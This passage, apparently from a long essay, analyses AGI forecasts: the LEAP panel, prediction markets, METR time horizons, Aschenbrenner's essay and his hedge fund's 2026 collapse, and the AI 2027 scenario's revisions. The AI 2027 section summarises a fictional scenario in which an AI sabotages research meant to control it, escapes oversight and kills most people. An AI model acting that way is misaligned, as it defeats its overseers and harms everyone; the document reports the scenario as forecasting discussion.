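| Year | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
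| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the panel gives AGI an even chance of arriving by about 2057 or 2058, so 2050 is too early to be its unconditional median. The calculation is approximate because it combines medians from two separate questions, but it shows how even a carefully built forecast loses its main condition when people shorten it to "AGI in 2050".

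Benaich's "AGI 2027", from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), is at the other extreme. The other eight predictions on the list are specific. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule assigning liability for purchases by AI agents, and another is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading lab's closed model.

The report deserves more attention than most forecasters because it grades its own predictions. Of the 69 made since 2018, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Lee notes its rule that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them, not just the easiest. That rule doesn't help with "AGI 2027", which has no conditions. The report comes out each autumn, so its writers may also have to grade the prediction months before 2027 ends.

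Benaich has invested in AI companies since 2013, and a nearby date for AGI may benefit his portfolio. He was more measured about the evidence in *The State of AI Report 2026*, the essay that launched the report, writing that "fully autonomous recursive improvement", in which AI improves itself without people, "remains to be demonstrated" (Benaich, 2026).

LEAP and Benaich could both be right. A system that most people would call AGI might arrive in 2027 and still fail LEAP's test for decades because it falls short in a few occupations. But Benaich's prediction, which leaves AGI undefined, spreads more easily. Lee built an article in Korean around Benaich's two-word prediction and used LEAP's definition mainly to ask how anyone could judge whether it had come true.

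### Prediction markets

On prediction markets, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Advocates argue that traders with money at stake will correct a bad price, but that requires enough traders. Saunders reported in *AIPolitics 15* that in May 2026 the price on the exchange Polymarket implied a 13% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, with only $68,000 traded on the question. A market on whether the "AI bubble" would burst by the end of 2026 had drawn $2.8 million, about forty times as much. In a market as small as the AGI one, a bet of a few thousand dollars can move the price noticeably.

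The contract also depended on an announcement by one company, OpenAI. OpenAI could announce AGI without most people agreeing that it had been reached, or another company could reach it first. Saunders still read the price as an 87% chance that the timeline of Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, was wrong. This reading left out the contract's wording, just as people leave out the wording of the Metaculus questions.

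Betting on LEAP's definition of AGI would also tie up money for decades, so markets cluster around dates a few years off. TechBullion, for example, reported that Kalshi's traders gave OpenAI a 40% chance of reaching AGI by 2030.

### Time horizons, and a forecast that lasted 18 days

AGI questions take years to settle, so the LEAP panel also forecasts milestones that come sooner. One of them is the time horizon, a measure created by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then has a model attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A time horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that the model works for two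 hours. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

When the eighth LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The panel's median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3.1 hours, most of the increase that the median expert had forecast by the end of the year.

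The experts' other answers were even more cautious. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would pass eight hours during 2027, but the median expert expected it in 2030, which implies a doubling only every two and a half years or longer after December. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Perhaps the experts had good reasons to expect a slowdown, or they may have given a sensible-sounding date without checking it against their own December forecast.

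### Todd's scorecard

Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and included his own answers when he scored forecasters in October 2026.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
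| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open mathematics problem | Researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the first two measures were higher than most of the panel's. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize-type problem by December 2027. In his ranking of the groups, superforecasters predicted progress that was far too slow, and the heads of AI companies predicted progress that was only slightly too fast. Todd found that when the heads said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18.

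In early 2025, progress had recently sped up, and nobody knew whether it would stay fast or return to the older trend. He attributes his errors to often forecasting something halfway between the two, which feels cautious but is wrong whichever trend continues.

### How far to trust the scoring

The direction of Todd's result is well supported. Anyone can check the benchmark scores, and the Forecasting Research Institute's own figures on time horizons show the same pattern. The evidence for his ranking of the groups is much weaker.

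He has an interest in the verdict. In March 2025 he argued that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and critics accused him of falling for chief executives' hype, so a scorecard that favors the executives also vindicates him. He does list his own misses, and he notes that he and most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

How accurate forecasters look depends on which forecasts are scored. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that one group's forecasts were mostly close. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, but they were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. An earlier analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, research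 output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. A scorecard made mostly of benchmarks will therefore make forecasters look too conservative about AI progress. Benchmark scores also rise together because the same models are tested on all of them, so misses on four benchmarks are closer to one independent error than to four.

How accurate company heads' predictions look depends on how much delay one allows. AI Forecast Ledger marks Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as a miss, along with predictions by Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Todd's rule would allow a delay of a year. An event predicted in six months that takes 18 is only a year late, but it takes three times as long as predicted. If the same factor applied to a forecast of AGI in three years, AGI would arrive in nine. The rule describes short forecasts made during a period of unusually fast progress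 and may not apply to long ones.

Superforecasters were sometimes less cautious than experts. On the LEAP panel, they expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did, and expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years earlier.

### The cost of hedging late

A forecaster can hedge around an early date as easily as a late one, so a later date isn't necessarily more careful, though people tend to treat it that way. LEAP hedges its 2050 estimate for AGI by giving a 20% chance that it arrives by 2039. Anyone who plans around 2050 alone ignores that chance of an earlier arrival.

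A forecast that is too late leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a regulator needs two years to set rules for AI that can reliably finish a full day's work unsupervised. If it relied on the median expert forecast of 2030, it would start in 2028. Todd expected an 80% horizon of about six hours by the end of 2026, and in October this seemed on track. An eight-hour horizon could then come in 2027, before the regulator had started. Starting too early would also have drawbacks, mainly wasted staff time and some lost credibility if nothing happened. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against settling on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures", which is easy to do when relying on a median.

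Forecasters moved in the wrong direction just before AI progress sped up. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked prominent forecasters and found that, of those who changed their timelines in 2025, all but Todd lengthened them. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their timelines shortened them. Around the turn of the year, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded a video explaining why so many experts had come to expect AGI later. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* recounts that opinion had already shifted back towards shorter timelines by the time he published it.

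## Situational Awareness: from essay to hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, put almost all his money behind his forecast, whereas Metaculus users and the LEAP panel had little to lose if theirs were wrong. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". At the same time he launched a hedge fund of the same name, a private investment fund that could borrow money and bet on prices falling, and the essay helped him raise money for it. In 2026 the fund gained 439% in six months and then lost two-thirds of its value in one month. Those results depended on which shares it held and how much it borrowed, so they are poor evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2027.

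### Counting tenfold increases

Aschenbrenner sets out the forecast in the essay's first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. He measures progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. He estimates how many separated OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) from GPT-4 (2023), then how many more orders of magnitude developers would add by the end of 2027.

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
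| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power used in training | 3,000 to 10,000 times | 100 times "very likely", 1,000 times plausible |
| Better algorithms | 10 to 100 times | 10 to 1,000 times, best guess 100 |
| Both together | 4.5 to 6 tenfold increases | 3 to 6 tenfold increases, best guess about 5 |

Aschenbrenner counts better algorithms along with added computing power because a method that needs a tenth of the computation has the same effect as ten times as many chips. He estimates that each had been multiplying effective computation about threefold a year, or about tenfold together. At that rate, the nearly five years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027 would bring close to his best guess of five tenfold increases, or 100,000 times.

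His third source of progress is "unhobbling", which means removing obvious limits on what a trained model can do, such as by letting it work through a problem step by step or giving it a web browser. He cites METR's finding that better fine-tuning, tools and supporting software raised GPT-4's success on one set of tasks from 5% to nearly 40%, without a larger model. He expected that by 2027 models would learn about an employer as a new recruit does, work on a problem for weeks and use a computer as people do. He defines AGI as a system that could "fully automate my or my friends' job", meaning the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

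The argument is weakest where Aschenbrenner infers ability from computation. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and infers that another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert with a doctorate. He had good data on the growth in computing, and test scores had risen with it. But nobody has a scale on which the step from preschooler to high-school student equals the step from high-school student to AI researcher, and he admits the comparison is "highly imperfect". Cotra had at least tried to estimate how much computation the final system would need.

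### How sure Aschenbrenner was

Aschenbrenner expresses several degrees of confidence in the same chapter. He writes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", and later that "we are on course" for it, but also that "the error bars are large". Developers were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw "a very real chance things stall out".

In an addendum, Aschenbrenner puts the most likely (modal) year for AGI "later this decade or so". He argues that developers were adding tenfold increases unusually fast and could not keep it up, because spending on one model could not grow much beyond a trillion dollars. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to need any number from one to twelve more tenfold increases. If developers add one a year for five years, AGI has about an 8% chance of arriving in each of those years. If each further increase then takes four years, the chance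 falls to about 2% a year. The first five years are the most likely, but the median is nine years away. Aschenbrenner accepts that people "can reasonably disagree" about the median.

Some of the coverage kept these caveats. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warned that "none of this is set in stone". *The AGI in 2027 Thesis*, from the business newsletter Every, put the year in its headline but also noted that most investors and founders dismissed the idea.

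### What he wanted from government

In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner argues that American AI companies protected their secrets no better than ordinary start-ups, and that China would steal key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. He wanted data centres cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases, strict vetting and monitoring of researchers, and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency. He thought these measures would take years to put in place and that only the government could provide many of them, so having them ready by his predicted date for AGI meant starting at once.

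Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him over a memo that criticised its security. OpenAI said that he had leaked internal information and that his security concerns were not the cause.

Another chapter, *IV. The Project*, makes a second dated prediction, that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". He expected the leading companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort like the one that built the atomic bomb, and Congress to spend trillions on chips and power. He insisted that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive". But he also called the project "the only sane" option, and a forecast that officials will act can persuade them to do so. He drew a parallel with Leo Szilard, the physicist who drafted Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons. The full American effort began more than two years after that letter.

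### Readers in Washington

The essay reached people close to power. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, praised it on social media, and according to Varma in *Trading 000*, the computer maker Michael Dell shared it too. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, thought as he read it that "some general or national security person" would decide it required action.

Goldman (2025) went further in a *Fortune* profile of Aschenbrenner, reporting that policymakers and national security officials had eagerly passed the essay around and that Aschenbrenner had held private discussions with policymakers. Goldman names no official for either claim. Both are plausible, but they concern who read the essay and who met its author. Showing that the essay influenced policy would take something like a memo, hearing or order that cited it, or an official who said it had changed a decision.

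Policies that match Leopold Aschenbrenner's advice are weak evidence of his influence, because other people were giving similar advice. He recommends RAND's report as the best public guide to protecting AI models. The US government was already restricting exports of advanced chips to China when he praised it for doing so.

### Who invested, and why

The fund's first backers were Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who invest together, and Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. They had links to Aschenbrenner before he published the essay. Patrick Collison reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021, and Friedman reportedly contacted him in 2023 after reading one of his blog posts. So he didn't meet them through the essay, though it may have helped persuade them to invest.

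Goldman's interviews provide more direct evidence. Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor who put in his own money and became an adviser, said, "I found his paper provocative," and liked that Aschenbrenner and his research director, the forecaster Carl Shulman, knew the AI industry from inside. Another investor, who runs a large hedge fund, remembered Aschenbrenner saying that AGI would affect the world economy so much that only the biggest and most easily traded markets could capture it. This is better evidence than survives for Dostert's or Simon's forecasts, because people who invested explained why. They cited the essay, its author and the expected size of AGI's effects, rather than the year 2027.

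The date probably also helped by making investment seem urgent. Aschenbrenner opened his announcement of the essay with "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI". An investor who believed this had reason to buy before other people caught on, and a date three years away suggested that waiting could mean missing the gains. On a podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said an investor could "maybe make 100x" if markets priced in AGI overnight.

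In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, and AI shares fell sharply. The fund bought while others sold, which Duncan said cemented Aschenbrenner's credibility. He travelled across the United States that year to raise more money, according to The Irish Times' *The 24-year-old AI prophet who learned the oldest rule of investing* (2026).

### From $1.5 billion to Citadel

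By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, after gaining 47% in the first half of the year. It held shares in companies that made chips, generated power or ran data centres. It also bet that the share prices of software companies would fall, because it expected AI to destroy much of their business. The Free Press' *How to Lose 35 Billion* names Salesforce and Intuit among these companies.

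| Period in 2026 | Return after fees | What $100 invested on 1 January became |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January to June | +439% | $539 |
| July | –67% | About $180 |
| July to September | –65% | $189 |

In July, investors began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of what followed. Memory-chip shares fell by about 30%, and rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet against it. Its banks made margin calls, demanding more cash or shares as security for their loans. The fund sold shares to meet these calls, which pushed prices down further.

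On 30 July, Ken Griffin's firm Citadel bought most of the fund's publicly traded portfolio for more than 10% below the market price. Aschenbrenner repaid his lenders, kept a stake in Anthropic and told investors, "I take full responsibility for these events."

Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September. Only people who had invested by January saw that gain, and $100 invested at the end of June was worth $35 by the end of September.

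By November, Aschenbrenner was planning what some people called "Situational Awareness 2.0". Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that he had talked to banks about borrowing again and might raise new money in 2027. He was also looking for a chief risk officer, and the fund's staff had grown from eight in June to about 30.

### Why the figures conflict

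Press reports differ on the fund's size before the collapse. Roytburg gives $45 billion "in capital", Baijal's *The Situational Awareness Collapse* gives $45 billion in assets, and the *Financial Times* gives more than $20 billion. Capital is investors' money, while total assets also include whatever the fund bought with loans. If a 67% loss left $10 billion, the fund started the month with about $30 billion of capital, assuming that investors added or withdrew little. That fits "more than $20 billion" and makes $45 billion look more like total assets. The Free Press's headline figure of $35 billion seems to come from subtracting $10 billion from $45 billion. If so, it probably overstates what investors lost.

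The reports on borrowing also conflict. Roytburg writes that the fund was "leveraged three to four times" and explains this as borrowing three to four dollars per dollar of capital. Traders more often use the phrase for total holdings worth three to four times capital, which would mean borrowing two to three dollars. If the holdings were worth four times capital, a 25% fall in their value would wipe out the investors, but if the fund borrowed four dollars per dollar of capital, a 20% fall would be enough.

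Regulatory filings can also make the fund's investments look larger than they are. Large investment managers in the United States must list many of their holdings every quarter on Form 13F. They report an option, the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price, at the value of the shares it covers. A fund that pays $10 million for the right to buy $100 million of shares therefore reports $100 million. Situational Awareness's filing for early 2025 showed about $459 million of Intel call options (rights to buy), but the fund had probably paid far less for them.

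Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, reported that filings released in February 2026 showed about $5.5 billion of exposure to American shares, but warned that they omit short positions and foreign investments. The figure is therefore an incomplete picture of the fund's bets, and options may have made it larger than the money invested. It can't be compared directly with the $1.5 billion figure from the previous October.

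### The date and the trade

Someone who expected AGI in 2050 could have made money on the same shares, because their prices depended on how much companies spent on data centres and how much investors expected them to spend, whether or not the spending produced AGI by 2027. Someone who was certain that AGI would arrive by 2027 could have bought the shares without borrowing, lost perhaps 30% on some of them in July and kept them.

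Borrowing made the difference because it magnifies losses. Suppose a fund has $100 of its investors' money, borrows $200 and buys $300 of shares. If the shares fall 20%, they are worth $240, the fund still owes $200, and its investors have $40. Its holdings have gone from three times its investors' money to six times. To get back to three, it must sell $120 of shares, half of what it has left, while prices are falling.

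The short positions lost money too, instead of softening the loss. Baijal, who teaches risk management at Columbia University, points out that buying chip makers and betting against software companies were both bets on enthusiasm for AI, which had faded. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, stayed near its record high throughout. According to the newsletter 76research, nobody can know how much of July's fall in AI shares came from the fund's selling.

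Aschenbrenner acknowledged in his essay that AI progress could stall, but his portfolio could hardly withstand one bad month. In 2024 he had said on a podcast that "not blowing up" was "task number one and two".

### Damodaran on conviction

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, criticises the way the fund bet on AI rather than the bet itself. He argues that fund managers treat conviction as a virtue, but that it leads them to put their money into a few holdings and borrow to buy more. A bad month that a cautious fund would survive can then ruin them (Knab, 2026, *Damodaran on Situational Awareness*).

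The mathematics of betting supports this. The Free Press describes the fund as going "full Kelly", after a formula for the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that pays even money, the formula is:

stake = 2*p* – 1

Here *p* is the chance of winning, and the stake is a share of the bettor's money. At 60% the right stake is 20%, and the bettor's money typically grows about 2% per bet. If the bettor believes the chance is 80% when it is really 60%, the formula gives a stake of 60%, and the money typically shrinks about 8% per bet, so the bettor goes broke despite backing the right side. Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, similarly argues that mathematics limits how fast a portfolio can grow, and that fortunes come more from the size and structure of a bet than from being right.

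Damodaran's argument suggests how a confident date could do harm even if it proved correct. A fund manager who believed AGI was three years away would have a reason to hold as much as possible, as soon as possible. It is uncertain whether this happened here, because none of the reported letters ties the borrowing to the date. Baijal compares the collapse to those of Long-Term Capital Management, Amaranth and Archegos. These three funds borrowed heavily without any forecast about AGI, so conviction about almost anything seems to be enough to prompt such borrowing.

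### Two scorecards

Two readers of the essay published scorecards of its predictions in 2026, one in March and one at mid-year. Both relied heavily on AI. Anthropic's Claude did most of the analysis for the first and helped to research and draft the second. The later one gave these grades:

| Prediction | Grade at mid-2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Models outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
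| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track |
| Investment in AI accelerates towards trillions of dollars | On track, ahead of forecast |
| Open-source models fall behind | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Open |
| US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| AI rapidly improves itself, 2027 to 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, 2030s | Too early |

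Aschenbrenner's spending forecasts, which mattered most to the fund, were his most accurate. He expected investment of about $500 billion a year by 2026 and $2 trillion by 2028, according to AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness*. He also expected a scramble for electricity. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that waiting times for large gas turbines had reached six years and that Meta had ordered ten gas plants for one data centre.

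The "wrong" grade is open to dispute. Aschenbrenner had expected a few American companies to be "way ahead", "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets". By mid-2026 the best freely available Chinese models were three to six months behind the leading private ones. Some American companies accused Chinese rivals of training on the output of their models, which is not quite the theft he had in mind but had a similar effect. The grader interpreted the prediction as a careful reader would have in 2024, and admitted that this choice determined the grade.

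In the March scorecard, the clearest miss was a different prediction, that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The highest estimate at the time was $60 billion. By July, on the figures Todd used, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion between them, so the prediction had come true or very nearly.

Both scorecards also favour predictions that are easy to check, such as numerical forecasts of growth in computing. Much of Aschenbrenner's advice to government depended on claims about China and national security, most of which are not numerical.

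The mid-year scorecard left the prediction of AGI by 2027 open because nobody had shown AI carrying out a research project from start to finish without help. Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI requires AI that can fully do a researcher's job, and his prediction runs through December 2027.

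## AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, ten months after Aschenbrenner's essay. It tells the story of an AI company that automates its own research and begins to lose control of the resulting AI before the end of 2027. The five writers considered 2027 the most likely single year for this to happen, but thought it would probably happen later. The scenario reached millions of people, including the US vice president, and the writers have since moved their forecasts later and then earlier again. There is much better evidence about who read it than about what readers did as a result.

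### A future told in months

Daniel Kokotajlo led the team, which became a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project. He had worked on forecasting at OpenAI and resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. In a shorter scenario written in August 2021, he had foreseen models reasoning in written steps, American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. The team cited that record in its introduction to AI 2027.

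Eli Lifland, who ranked first on RAND's all-time forecasting leaderboard, and Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group, worked on AI 2027 full time. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, and Lifland told AXRP that this was probably a very large part of the scenario's success. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

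The story opens in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants that people can ask to order a burrito. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, then trains a model with 200 times the computation of GPT-4. By early 2026, its AI speeds up its progress in AI software by 50%. By early 2027, AI does nearly all the coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. Each new model then helps build a better one, and within about a year OpenBrain has superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task.

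Employees notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. Someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. If the committee votes to continue, the AI spreads through the government and the economy, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, the company uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer design, and people survive.

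The writers thought the first ending was more likely. They added the second partly to avoid seeming more confident of disaster than they were. Lifland said they had also tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the safety problem within a few months, but could not make the politics realistic.

They wrote in such detail because they found claims about the future often "frustratingly vague". They encouraged people who disagreed to say so publicly, so that anyone could judge years later who had been right. Lifland also thought a scenario would feel more real than an abstract argument and more people would read it to the end. The team denied trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and said it hoped none of the scenario would happen.

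### Why the title said 2027

The 2027 date came from an early draft that the team began in 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027. Lifland explained that they kept the dates as his median slipped because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the story. They could justify this because 2027 was still close to their modal year.

The scenario also left out most of the chance events that might delay AI. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025) gives the example of a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest. Each is too unlikely to include in a story about the most likely course of events. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 – 0.7³, or about 66%, so the median forecast has to allow for such delays.

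AI 2027 had to give its fictional AI particular goals, and Lifland recalled putting the chance that this choice was right at perhaps 10% or 20%. Readers who took the story as an exact forecast were therefore misreading it, but the title encouraged that reading.

### The first readers

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Lifland put the response at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Later that year 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, turned the scenario into a YouTube video that drew millions of views.

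Much of this attention focused on the year. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) talked to Kokotajlo for the *New York Times*, which titled the transcript "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Even a careful reader could reduce the scenario to its date. In *My response to AI 2027*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) wrote that the scenario "predicts that by 2027 we will have made superhuman AI". Lifland said that more people had focused on the timeline than the team expected, partly because of the scenario's name. On balance he was pleased, because many readers had come to think that AGI could arrive soon.

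Chinese writers reported on the scenario within a day. Sina Finance and The Paper, two large news sites, ran the same article about a "doomsday timeline". It left out everything to do with China, including the stolen model and the race between governments, so the story was only about AI escaping human control. Most Chinese posts drew few readers in the first days, but a thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu had 155,000 views. Many people in the thread objected to the scenario's portrayal of China.

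### What Vance took from it

In May 2025, soon after Kokotajlo's interview, Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know. He worried that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

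Readers of the scenario disagreed about this answer. One critic argued online that most of the text is a thriller about an arms race and would teach officials that America must beat China. If the writers had wanted Vance to consider a pause, the critic said, they had failed. Another reader replied that Washington had treated new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade. This reader thought it was a remarkable success for one piece of writing that a vice president had left open the possibility of a pause for fear of losing control of AI.

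Vance's answer is consistent with both views. He left the question of a pause open, but Douthat had raised it. American officials were already making his objection about China before the scenario came out. The exchange is good evidence that a senior official read the scenario, but it does not show that he changed his mind about anything.

### Bets, careers and grants

People are known to have bet very little money on the scenario. The writers invited sceptics to bet against them and confirmed two bets within a few weeks. In one, each side put up $100 on whether AI would reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. In the other, the writers bet $100 against $800 that *AI 2027* would prove at least as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. They also offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed with the results.

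The scenario probably drew some people into new careers. Lifland said that some had entered AI safety because of it, and he thought many of them had a clearer idea of the danger than if they had arrived by another route. He gave no numbers or names. He is well placed to notice newcomers because he advises them and wrote a guide to what readers could do, but this also means he mostly hears from people whom the scenario impressed. The 80,000 Hours video is another likely route, because the organisation exists to help people choose careers, but its view count doesn't measure how many viewers changed jobs.

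The clearest link between AI 2027 and grants is through Alexander, one of its writers. He said in 2026 that he had recently recommended grants to organisations developing ways to monitor data centres, a technology that the team's later proposals depend on. Because he helped to write both AI 2027 and those proposals, he was acting on his own beliefs, as Kokotajlo had with his savings. By contrast, several investors in Aschenbrenner's fund had explained what drew them to it.

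### Later, then earlier

The team's forecasts had begun to change before the scenario came out. AI Futures Project has published a record of the writers' median forecasts for the year AGI will arrive. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
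| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and that his forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims that AGI is near, had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it came out. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, felt misled. He also wrote that Kokotajlo agreed with him that AGI would probably not come this decade. This was barely true, because a median of about 2030 gives nearly even odds of AGI by the end of 2029, whereas Marcus was sure that it would not come during President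 Trump's second term.

Marcus also argued that the country had built its entire AI policy around a fantasy. He wrote that the White House took its cues from podcasts whose hosts had promoted the scenario and refused to let him reply. Krishnan's annoyance suggests that he had taken the date seriously. But Marcus named no order, budget or bill that depended on the date, and the White House could have gotten the belief that AGI was near from the leaders of AI companies, who were also saying so.

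On 22 November, more than seven months after the scenario was published, the writers added a note to its introduction. They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer".

### How a delay of two years became seven

On 31 December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model, and in January several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of the world. The *Daily Mirror*'s headline was "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". The group published a correction on 27 January, naming the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post*, *Inc* and the *Mirror*.

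Most of these reports compared the writers' old modal year with a date from the new model. The group had produced that date by running the model once with every input at its median, which can give a different answer from the median of many runs with varied inputs. The inputs were also Lifland's, and Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did, but the reporters presented the result as Kokotajlo's view.

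In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for AGI from 2027 to 2034, a seven-year change that shows how large the error could become.

| What is compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | One or two years |
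| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About two and a half years |
| Voss's figures | 2027 | 2034 | Seven years |

The 2027 in the scenario's title is the modal year. Voss gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence, a later milestone than AGI.

The writers had made such mistakes easy. They admitted that they had not given much prominence to their old medians or their new modal year. The model's website used to open with Lifland's inputs, which were labeled as his beside the graphs, but journalists knew Kokotajlo better. The group has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

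### The forecasts of 2026

By the time Voss wrote, the forecasts had been moving back toward earlier dates for six months. The April update, which moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder earlier, to 2028, had the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", according to AI Futures Project's archive.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had added a method based on "uplift", which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies write code with AI. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and assumed that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. He also estimated that the gain (uplift minus one) was doubling every five months. The gain would therefore have to double about 4.2 times to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 21 months and put the automated coder in May 2028.

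The inputs are uncertain enough to move the predicted date by more than a year. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the gain was doubling about every three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. A METR study put uplift at only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. A starting uplift of 1.2 and Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months would put the date at May 2029.

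The August update also changed what the forecasts meant by stating that their dates assumed development would go as fast as was technically possible. Until then, it had been unclear whether they allowed for governments slowing AI down. The stated assumption makes the forecasts easier to interpret, because a law that delays AGI would not prove them wrong. But anyone who wants to know when AGI will actually arrive has to add their own estimate of what governments will do.

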